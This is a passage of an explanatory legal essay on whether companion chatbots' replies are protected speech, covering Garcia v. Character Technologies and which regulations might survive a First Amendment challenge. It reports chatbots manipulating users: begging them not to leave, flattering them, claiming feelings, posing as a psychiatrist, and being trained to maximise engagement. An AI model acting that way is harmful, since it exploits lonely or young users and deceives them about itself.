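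China also gives its government the most power over content, because officials can punish a companion's opinions about history, religion or the state under the same article that forbids manipulation. Australian and British regulators have narrower lists of harmful subjects. The EU's bans depend on technique and harm rather than subject.

Without copying China's political controls, other countries could adopt its rule that a chatbot must stop when the user asks to leave. To enforce it, an official only has to check whether the chatbot stopped. The ban on inducing dependence is much harder to separate from government control, because someone has to decide how much affection is too much. The Chinese closures suggest that when that limit is vague and the state can shut a service down, companies may withdraw companions that the law allows.

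## Are a chatbot's replies protected speech?

American courts have not decided whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from restricting free speech. If a companion's "I love you" is protected, a state will need a good justification for forbidding it; otherwise, legislators can regulate it almost as freely as they regulate products such as car brakes.

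The First Amendment limits governments, including courts that award damages, but not private companies. A Replika user has no constitutional complaint when Luka makes her companion colder, though she might have one if a state ordered Luka to do it.

### Who could hold the right

Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between the possible speech rights of AI systems, their users and their developers. With companion chatbots, the person who wrote the character might also have speech rights.

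| Possible holder | Basis of the claim | Main weakness | How it applies to "I love you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | It chose the training, the instructions and the limits | It didn't choose the sentence | Strong if it designed a loving character, weaker if the affection came from training for engagement |
| Author of the persona | They invented the character, as a novelist would | The model supplies nearly all the words | Strong for the written description, doubtful for the reply |
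| User | They want to hear the reply | The claim covers only replies they want | Strong if they asked for romance, weak if they are trying to log off |
| The system | It produced the words | It probably has no interests for a right to protect | Very weak at present |

The argument that a chatbot has its own right to free speech is the easiest to set aside. Some legal scholars think AI may become independent enough of its makers for its speech to count as its own. Brown replies that a right must protect an interest, and current language models probably have no interests. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Brown cites, doubt that a language model can even make an assertion, because losing credibility isn't bad for it. If they are right, a chatbot that writes "I love you" has not claimed to love anyone.

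People who write personas have a better claim to protection. Someone who describes a possessive boyfriend chose those words, and the description is as much speech as a short story is. The boyfriend's replies are less clearly the writer's speech. Brown reports the argument of another philosopher, Fisher, that people who prompt a model have too little control over the details to be the sole author of what it produces. Ayrin, for instance, did not write the two other lovers that ChatGPT gave her companion Leo. But a law against jealous characters would also stop people from publishing the ones they had written, so it would restrict the writers' own speech even if the replies were nobody's speech.

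Most of the legal argument concerns the other two candidates, the operator and the user.

### The case for protection

The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson made an early and influential case for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), based on the rights of both speakers and listeners. As Brown recounts, they argue that AI companies train their models to produce some kinds of content and inhibit others, in line with the companies' preferences. They also argue that users have a right to receive information. A law against AI output that criticised the government or discussed abortion would keep people from arguments they might find persuasive, even if legislators worded it neutrally.

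In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) focuses on the user. He writes that readers who dislike big technology companies can ignore the companies' rights, because restrictions on AI treat citizens as too gullible to encounter certain ideas. One of his precedents is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm to the post office that they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. The case helps his argument because the Court relied on the recipients' rights and didn't need to decide whether a foreign government had any.

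Both arguments are more persuasive given what a government could do without such a limit. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a repost of an essay by the law professor Jane Bambauer, mentions Volokh's example of whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor. If chatbot output were not speech at all, it is hard to see which part of the First Amendment would prevent such a ban. China already forbids companion chatbots to produce certain opinions about history and the state.

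The arguments are most persuasive about politics, but American free-speech law also covers novels, films and video games, which make people care about characters who don't exist. An adult who chooses a romantic companion chatbot wants to be told that it loves him, much as a romance reader wants a happy ending. Barthold also cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not tell a man alone at home what to read or watch.

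The listener's right is much weaker when the listener doesn't want the reply. If a user types "I'm off to bed" and her companion answers "Please don't leave, I need you!", a law against that answer doesn't take away anything she asked to hear. Even some defenders of protection are uneasy about relying on listeners' rights. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman considers it obvious that a chatbot's words are speech, but is "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating the right of a listener who was allegedly addicted to them and used them to harm himself.

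Not everyone who thinks the law protects chatbots thinks it should. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. Mei thinks this approach protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and risks letting the First Amendment block government action in general, including rules that protect children from manipulation.

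### The case against

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He reasoned that protected speech needs a speaker with rights, and that AI outputs have none. The AI has no constitutional rights. The company built a system that can produce almost any statement, including many that nobody there has thought of or would agree with, so the output doesn't express the company's views any more than a child's remarks express her parents'. The user only asked a question, and the answer isn't the user's speech, just as a friend's answer wouldn't be.

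The University of Colorado's technology law clinic, TLPC, made a similar argument in a brief in the *Garcia* case. The clinic contended that language models generate text statistically and without human intent, and it compared free speech with copyright, which does not cover works that no human created. The comparison is weak because copyright law determines who may own a text, while the First Amendment limits the government's power to suppress one. For example, a state can't ban *Pride and Prejudice* even though the novel is in the public domain.

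Salib's point about intention is harder to answer, but it applies better to some chatbots than to others. When ChatGPT tells a girl that her second poem has the stronger ending, nobody at OpenAI intended that message. But if Ani follows xAI's instructions to play a lovestruck girlfriend and tells a man that she adores him, xAI has chosen the message and left only the wording to the model. It doesn't matter that nobody at xAI adores him, because novels are protected speech even though novelists don't mean their characters' declarations.

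Chai's experiment in selecting replies for engagement is closer to what Salib describes, because a chatbot could declare love without anyone at the company intending it to. If protection depended on intention, an operator that deliberately designed a jealous, clinging companion would have a stronger free-speech claim than one whose companion became that way by accident in training. That strange result is a good reason not to let the whole question depend on what the operator meant.

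The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest. Salib accepts that rules about AI can indirectly restrict people's own speech. He thinks courts should still review those rules, though less strictly, so he would not simply let Florida ban criticism of its governor.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first American judge to consider whether a companion chatbot's replies are protected speech declined to decide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had spent months talking mainly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that one of them told him it loved him, asked him to stay faithful to it and, in their last exchange, urged him to "come home". Garcia claimed negligence, defective design, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices,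 wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that Character.AI was not a product. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their request on 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

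Conway first let Character.AI argue, on its users' behalf, that they had a right to receive the characters' replies. People usually can't assert somebody else's rights in court, but judges make exceptions for businesses whose customers would lose something. She compared the company to a beer seller who in 1976 successfully challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.

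The company still had to show that those replies were speech, and Conway found its reasoning insufficient. It had compared its characters with characters in video games and people on social media. She replied that the question was how they were similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot, dialogue and music, and the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

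People sometimes overstate this ruling as a holding that AI output is not speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that Conway tied her refusal to the early stage of the case, so the company could have tried again with more evidence and a better argument.

Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the other claims proceed. For the product liability claims, her order separated defects in the app from "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design choices included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms, which according to the complaint included stuttering and saying "Uhm".

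Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He is right about the mannerisms, since "Uhm" is part of what the character says. His criticism is less convincing when applied to a missing report button, which a lawyer can describe without quoting any replies.

Goldman also faults Conway for overlooking *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users. The court reasoned that calling a game addictive is another way of calling it engaging, and that expression stays protected even if it has a powerful effect. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise says the *Garcia* ruling "misses the mark".

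Character.AI asked for permission to appeal immediately. The free-speech group FIRE supported the request, arguing that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool and that higher courts shouldn't have to wait years to say so (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). No appeals court ruled on the question. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

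### Cases since *Garcia*

Other cases have yet to settle whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT played a part in a man's killing of his mother and himself. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge refused because related cases in state courts wouldn't resolve all the claims, so the ruling doesn't help answer the speech question. In July, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* still found no definitive guidance from the courts.

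The next ruling on this question may also come from Florida. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her lawsuit, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling in her case might not settle much for companion chatbots, because helping someone plan an attack is very different from telling a user he is loved.

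### The question *Moody* left open

Conway drew on a Supreme Court case about social media, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws to stop large platforms from removing or demoting certain posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to show. The First Amendment protects those choices, much as it protects a newspaper editor's.

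The majority did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that simply gives people whatever their past behaviour suggests they want. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, considered a platform whose owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out which posts those are. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has still made an expressive choice, but left the question open, and an opinion by one justice doesn't bind other courts. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the work of such a tool than that of an algorithm carrying out its owner's decision.

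Companion chatbots fall at both ends of Barrett's range. In 2025 OpenAI wrote a rule that its models should respect users' ties to other people, then trained them to follow it. The rule is a human judgement about how to treat lonely people, even if the model applies it imperfectly. By contrast, an operator that trains its model only to prolong conversations lets the training process determine which feelings keep users talking.

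A federal judge in California has since considered whether social media feeds are protected speech. California's SB 976 bars platforms from sending minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked Judge Edward Davila to block parts of the law, but he refused on 5 August 2026 because they were unlikely to win on free-speech grounds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, since a decision to bar posts about self-harm involves a moral judgement. But he considered a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' apparent interests. For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that they will watch them, not because its directors want to express a view about cats.

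The same reasoning would fit Chai's experiment well. If software selects "I missed you" because it predicts that the reply will prolong the conversation, the operator hasn't expressed an opinion about the user, just as TikTok doesn't express an opinion about cats by recommending cat videos to people likely to watch them. A flattering chatbot is perhaps the closest thing to a mirror, because it repeats the user's own opinions with praise added.

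But the comparison has limits. A feed arranges posts that other people wrote, and a user can still search for a post that the feed no longer recommends. A chatbot composes its own replies, so a rule against "I missed you" blocks the message entirely rather than making it harder to find. Davila's ruling was also preliminary and concerned children.

Brown doubts the underlying distinction between predicting and expressing. A local newspaper editor who publishes only what readers find engaging, because people who work all day deserve some fun, is still making an editorial choice. An operator could defend an affectionate companion in the same way, by arguing that lonely people deserve some warmth. That defence would be more believable if the operator didn't also have the companion try to keep users talking after they say goodnight.

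### The price of claiming authorship

An operator that claims a companion's replies as its own expression gains a free-speech argument but will find it harder to blame anyone else for them. The clearest example is a social media case, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeal court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous "challenge" to her. The court reasoned from *Moody* that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so TikTok could not rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post.

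This conflicts with the SB 976 ruling, which treats a similar feed as no one's message. Platforms would like to treat a feed as their own speech when a state regulates it and as other people's content when a family sues. Chatbot operators have less room to do this because their software writes the words. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from a firm that defended Character.AI, acknowledges that courts seem increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least early in a case. Character.AI might try to attribute a reply to the user who created the character, but Garcia alleged that even custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

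An operator might prefer not to be considered the author of a chatbot's replies, because authors can be sued for defamation. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* that ChatGPT helps users draft content that they then own, and that supplying a draft isn't publication. It later emphasised its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, which it called "repeated, prominent, clear, and specific" (Johnson (2025), in *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court*). OpenAI won the case in May 2025.

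Such a warning would be less effective for a companion chatbot. It can stop a sensible reader from believing a false accusation, but people respond to affection even when they know it comes from a machine.

Goldman thinks this problem may explain Character.AI's approach in *Garcia*. The company emphasised its users' right to receive the replies, which let it avoid saying who had published them, so it could still deny being a publisher in a later defamation case. He thinks this omission left it without some of its best arguments and confused the judge.

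Authorship is compatible with free speech protection. A newspaper is the author of its editorials and has full First Amendment protection for them, though it can still lose a libel case. Claiming authorship of a chatbot's replies may even help its operator. If the First Amendment covers the replies, it would probably defeat most injury claims based on them unless the family suing could meet the demanding test for incitement, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. The operator would then seldom have to pay damages for the effects of its chatbot's words, despite having accepted responsibility for them.

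Such broad protection would be hard to justify for operators of companion chatbots, who know so much about their users. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) wants American courts to hold the companies accountable. But the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* warns that operators would respond to broad liability by restricting anything that might bring them to court.

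The same evidence often supports both an operator's claim to authorship and its liability for harm. OpenAI successfully retrained ChatGPT to discourage emotional reliance, and it could cite this to show that the chatbot's manner is OpenAI's own editorial choice. An injured user could cite it to show that OpenAI was able to prevent the harm, which matters because Conway based a duty of care partly on the companies' ability to control the risk. American procedure lets a defendant make inconsistent arguments in the alternative, but a judge may take note when an operator claims control of its chatbot under the First Amendment and denies it when contesting liability.

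### Expression and thought in European law

European judges have less need to decide whether a chatbot's reply is speech before judging whether a rule about it is lawful. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the freedom of companies as well as individuals to "receive and impart information and ideas". The Italian legal scholar Marco Bassini, whom Brown cites, sees no apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content from that kind of protection.

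But Article 10 also allows a state to restrict expression for listed reasons, including protecting health and other people's rights. The restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society, which in practice means proportionate to its aim. The European Court of Human Rights gives states more latitude to restrict commercial speech than political speech. A court could therefore accept that "I love you" is expression, uphold a ban on using it to sell upgrades to children, and strike down a ban on companions that criticise the government.

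Article 9 of the Convention also guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The First Amendment doesn't mention freedom of thought by name. Under the Convention, states may limit how people manifest their religion or beliefs, but not thought itself. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers warned that personalised algorithmic persuasion could affect people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed in 2021 that freedom of thought includes freedom from having one's thoughts impermissibly altered.

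That idea fits companion chatbots because some people use them to think aloud. An operator that secretly used a widow's grief to change what she wanted would come close to what Shaheed described. But an absolute right can't be balanced against other interests, so courts would have to confine it to extreme cases. Otherwise, advertisements, sermons and sad songs would violate it too, since they also influence people's feelings. The Convention also binds states, not companies, so a user would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her from the operator. Judges have had little occasion to develop freedom of thought to cover such claims.

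Freedom of thought would also limit regulators. A government that used companion chatbots to calm its critics would be trying to change what they think, and requiring operators to report users' political confessions would force users to reveal their thoughts.

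## Which limits on operators could survive a free-speech challenge?

American courts would probably uphold a rule that a companion chatbot must stop when the user asks to leave, but strike down New York's ban on flattering children. Both predictions assume that the First Amendment at least partly protects a chatbot's replies, which courts haven't decided. If it doesn't protect them, nearly every rule discussed here should survive.

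### Three levels of scrutiny

A judge first decides how closely to scrutinise a law, and that choice often determines who wins. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a ruling on pornography websites, sets out three levels of scrutiny.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass, and few do. It applies to content-based rules, which restrict speech because of what it says, such as a law banning companion chatbots from saying "I love you." The state must show that its rule is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest.

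Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral rules, which restrict speech for reasons other than its message. The state needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that made every chatbot pause for ten minutes after three hours would probably get this test, because it would apply regardless of what the conversation was about.

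Rational-basis review is the easiest test for a law to pass. It applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as fraud, obscenity and incitement, and the state wins if there is any conceivable reason for the law.

Judges are most suspicious of laws that favour one opinion over another. A rule that stopped companion chatbots from discussing divorce would be content-based. A rule that let them advise users to stay married but not to divorce would also discriminate by viewpoint, which governments may almost never do.

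### Violent games and talk therapy

A state can't avoid strict scrutiny just by limiting a rule to children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court refused to create a new exception for violence because states have no tradition of keeping it from children, as they do with sexual material. The studies California cited found a correlation between violent games and aggression but didn't show that the games caused it, and the effects were about as large as those of television cartoons.

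A state defending a ban on flattery could cite the randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which is better evidence of cause than California had in *Brown*, though it studied adults and found only a small effect. The state could also argue that a chatbot, unlike a video game, can learn what makes a particular child lonely. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts, who are both still on the Court, agreed only with the result in that case and warned against assuming that new technology works like older media.

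A more recent case, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), is closer to companion chatbots because it concerns a counsellor who treats clients only by talking. In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The counsellor, Kaley Chiles, challenged the law as it applied to her conversations, and the Supreme Court ruled for her by eight votes to one.

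Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment, which is conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it that. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let Chiles affirm a client's gay identity but not help a client who wanted to change it. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, and SCOTUSblog reported that they strongly hinted the law would fail.

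Gorsuch described two situations in which a law may restrict speech incidentally without facing strict scrutiny. In the first, the speech is bound up with unlawful conduct, such as offering contraband for sale. In the second, the state forbids conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires may stop a protester from burning a flag.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but suggested that a content-based rule for doctors and counsellors might not trigger strict scrutiny if it favoured no viewpoint and posed no real risk of suppressing ideas. Counting Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, three justices might accept such a rule, two short of a majority. They would also have to extend this reasoning from clinics to companion apps.

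### When a state makes companies speak

The First Amendment also restricts laws that force people to say things. The main exception is that judges are more lenient when a law makes a speaker disclose only factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. This exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. The Court restated the exception in *Chiles*.

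*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows how narrow the exception is. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients about state-funded abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test, partly because abortion is controversial. Unlicensed clinics had to disclose only the plain fact that they had no medical licence, but in some places their advertisements had to carry this notice in as many as 13 languages, which the Court found too burdensome.

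States are now testing the exception with health warnings on social media. According to KUNC's *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025), a Colorado law would have required a pop-up about social media's possible effects on the developing brain. Minors would have seen it every 30 minutes once they had spent an hour on a platform in a day, or during the night. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the law, treating such warnings as non-commercial disclosures. Goldman's *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the court rejected the *Zauderer* test and applied strict scrutiny, which the law failed.

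Colorado has appealed, with the support of Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia. California's attorney general defends the warnings as "fact-based notices" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado*, 2026). NetChoice, the trade association that won the Colorado case, disagrees. In its challenge to a similar Minnesota law, it argues that the effects of social media on mental health are a matter of "intense scholarly and social debate" (MediaPost, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). On 13 November, it also sued New York over warning labels (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

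### Keeping children out

*Paxton* is states' best precedent for age checks. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It reasoned that states may keep children from seeing material that is obscene for them, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, because the law impedes adults' access to speech they have a right to see.

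A state could use *Paxton* to defend age checks for sexually explicit role-play. The ruling is less useful for regulating a companion that says "I missed you", because affection isn't obscene, even for minors. But some courts have begun to allow limits on minors' use of social media in general. Masnick (2026) complains in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling* that age checks are spreading well beyond pornography.

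Federal appeals courts reached similar results in Florida and Ohio by different routes. Florida restricts minors' accounts on platforms with features such as infinite scrolling, push notifications and autoplaying videos, according to Orlando Weekly. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), a divided Eleventh Circuit panel let the state enforce the law during its appeal. The majority considered the law "likely content neutral" and found it passed intermediate scrutiny, according to News From The States' *Attorney general will now aggressively enforce social media ban minors*. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports that the court has since reversed the injunction against the law.

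Ohio requires parental consent before children under 16 open accounts. In the lead opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), Judge Eric Clay accepted that the law is content-based but found that it survives strict scrutiny. He called parental consent a "marginal burden", the Associated Press (2026) reported. The second judge in the majority agreed with the result but wrote separately, so Clay's reasoning may carry less weight than the outcome suggests. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) hopes a higher court will overturn the ruling.

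In the Ohio case, according to internetcases' summary of the ruling, NetChoice could not rely on the rights of young users because its members' commercial interest in keeping minors engaged conflicted with those users' welfare. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the judge let Character.AI argue on behalf of its users. If other courts follow the Ohio ruling, an operator accused of exploiting children may have to defend its chatbot's replies as its own speech.

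Trial judges have blocked similar laws for social media in other states. Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors* describes a February 2026 injunction against a Virginia law that limited children under 16 to an hour a day on each platform unless a parent agreed otherwise. California's SB 1119 sets comparable limits for companion chatbots, so their operators will probably cite that ruling. In June, a Nebraska judge blocked age checks and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

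### Can a state regulate the design instead?

Florida's success suggests that legislators should regulate a product's features rather than its words. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, gives the same advice. It proposes that users be able to exit without obstacles and receive break reminders every two hours and summaries of how long each session lasted. By default, every chatbot would limit sycophancy and avoid personal pronouns and simulated empathy, but users with an account could switch on more intimate features.

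The exit and the session summary are ordinary design features, but applying the limit on sycophancy requires reading a chatbot's replies to tell whether it flatters people. A companion's warmth consists largely of its words, whereas a social media platform's design is separate from its posts. NetChoice interprets *Chiles* as ending states' attempts to relabel speech as conduct, and the commission's proposal on empathy looks vulnerable to that argument. Letting adults opt in lightens the burden, but courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based burdens as well as bans.

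Some design rules could survive the free-speech objection. A useful check is whether an inspector could enforce the rule without understanding the conversation. Rules about exit buttons, timers and delete functions pass this check, and a court would probably treat them as content-neutral. But a rule can fail the check and still be content-neutral. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a city's special rules for billboards advertising something elsewhere were content-neutral, even though an inspector has to read the billboard to apply them.

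Judges also disagree about features that look like simple design choices. Florida's law includes displays of likes in its list of addictive features, and the Eleventh Circuit treated the law as content-neutral. The Ninth Circuit ruled in September 2025 that a California limit on showing minors the number of likes was content-based and probably unconstitutional.

### Eleven predictions

The table applies these cases to rules for companion chatbots. Every result is a prediction, because no appeals court has ruled on one.

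| Rule | What it would prevent | Test a court would probably apply | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is a machine | Users mistaking it for a person | *Zauderer* | Survives if short and factual |
| Crisis protocol | A suicidal user receiving no offer of help | *Zauderer* or strict | Probably survives |
| Ban on deception | Lies that cost users money, privacy or safety | Rational basis for fraud, strict for other falsehoods | Survives if limited to harmful lies |
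| Ban on obstructing exit | A chatbot carrying on after the user asks to stop | Intermediate | Probably survives |
| Ban on flattery or claimed feelings | Exaggerated praise, "I was lonely without you" | Strict | Fails for adults and probably for children |
| Limits on memory and data use | Operators exploiting what users confide | Intermediate if general, strict if aimed at certain messages | Depends on the wording |
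| Limits on optimising for engagement | Training that rewards keeping people in the chat | Intermediate | Slightly more likely to survive than not |
| Age assurance | Minors using features meant for adults | Intermediate for explicit sexual material, disputed for the rest | Survives for explicit material |
| Audits | Operators overlooking or hiding problems | Lenient for facts, strict for opinions | Survives if factual |
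| Duty of care | Foreseeable injury | Varies with the claim | Best chance if the user must prove injury |
| Duty of loyalty | Operators using the relationship against the user | Intermediate if limited to self-dealing | Uncertain |

### Notices and crisis messages

A notice that the user is talking to an AI states a fact that nobody disputes, so it is easier to defend than Colorado's warnings. An operator could still argue that *Zauderer* doesn't apply, since paying for a conversation with a companion doesn't make it commercial speech, any more than paying for a novel does. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring the notice where the operator sells the product and as a small permanent label in the chat. Both bills that JCOTS studied would have added a pop-up every 30 minutes, the same interval as in Colorado, which is more open to the complaint that the state is interrupting the conversation.

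A notice that companion chatbots make people lonelier would be much harder to defend. The longest trials found that making a chatbot warmer had no reliable average effect on loneliness, so a judge could hardly call the statement uncontroversial.

A requirement to follow a crisis protocol depends on the subject of the conversation, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The requirement would probably survive even then, because preventing suicide is a compelling interest and giving a telephone number is a small burden. The law should leave the rest of the reply to the operator. Oregon, for instance, lets some terminally ill adults end their lives with a doctor's help, and a law that made chatbots argue against that choice would take one side in a moral dispute.

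### Lies

States have always punished fraud, but not every false statement is fraud. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and in *Chiles* it cited that case as a warning against expanding the old exceptions to free-speech protection. A ban on every false claim by a chatbot would therefore face strict scrutiny.

A narrower ban could cover lies that lead a user to pay, reveal a secret or take a risk. It would apply to the Meta chatbot that promised to keep a confidence, and to the one that persuaded a man to travel to meet it. It could also cover false claims of expertise. JCOTS notes that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's developer in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. The law should exempt fiction the user has asked for, since a woman who creates a human boyfriend character isn't deceived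 when it claims to be human.

### Goodbyes

A state could restrict clingy goodbyes by forbidding replies that discourage users from leaving, as SB 1119 does for children, but courts would probably apply strict scrutiny because that rule depends on what the reply says. It could instead copy China's rule that the app must stop when the user presses a button or uses a set word, and also forbid notifications until the user returns. These limits would apply regardless of content, blocking both "Please don't leave, I need you!" and "Did you see today's weather?"

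*Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) is a helpful precedent for the second rule. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let people order a company to stop sending them mail, because nobody has a right to force even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. The householder, not an official, decided which mail was unwelcome. An exit rule would work the same way, and it could protect adults as well as children.

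A limit that takes effect when a user presses a button to leave wouldn't help someone who only hints at leaving. If a widower writes that it is getting late, his companion chatbot could still beg him to stay until he presses the button.

### Flattery and claimed feelings

New York's ban is content-based and may also discriminate by viewpoint, because it lets a chatbot call a boy's essay dreadful but perhaps not brilliant. SB 1119 has a similar weakness. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a child's companion chatbot from claiming to be conscious, but it lets the chatbot deny being conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, so a judge might conclude that California has taken a side on that question. The state would answer that it is preventing children from believing false claims about a product.

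These rules would be easier to defend if parents could switch the limits off, as with some of SB 1119's other settings. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court objected that California was imposing what the state thought parents ought to want. If parents had the final say, the state could argue that it was helping them instead of deciding for them.

Legislators could also limit the rule to sales pitches. A chatbot that says "If you don't upgrade, we'll drift apart" is proposing a purchase, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A ban on that pitch would probably survive a challenge for users of any age. Judges can strike down one part of a law and keep the rest, so California would do better to defend its rule on spending separately from its rule on feelings.

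### Memory and training

Unlike a rule that lets users delete everything or switch off all long-term memory, New York's rule depends on what the chatbot would have said, because it bars the use of material from earlier sessions only if that material concerns health or personal matters. Operators would probably cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) against it. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing but allowed many other uses. Mei notes that opponents of a California law on children's data have relied on the same case.

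*Sorrell* makes it harder to defend a law that bans only the use of grief to target advertisements. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions would have been easier to justify. A state could therefore let operators use sensitive disclosures only to provide the service the user asked for or to respond to an emergency, which would cover advertisers without singling them out.

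Limits on training are harder to classify. An inspector could use an operator's records to check whether it rewarded its model for keeping users in the chat, without judging what the replies said. The operator would call its choice of what to reward an editorial decision, and the state would respond by citing the preliminary California ruling that compared a personalised feed to a mirror.

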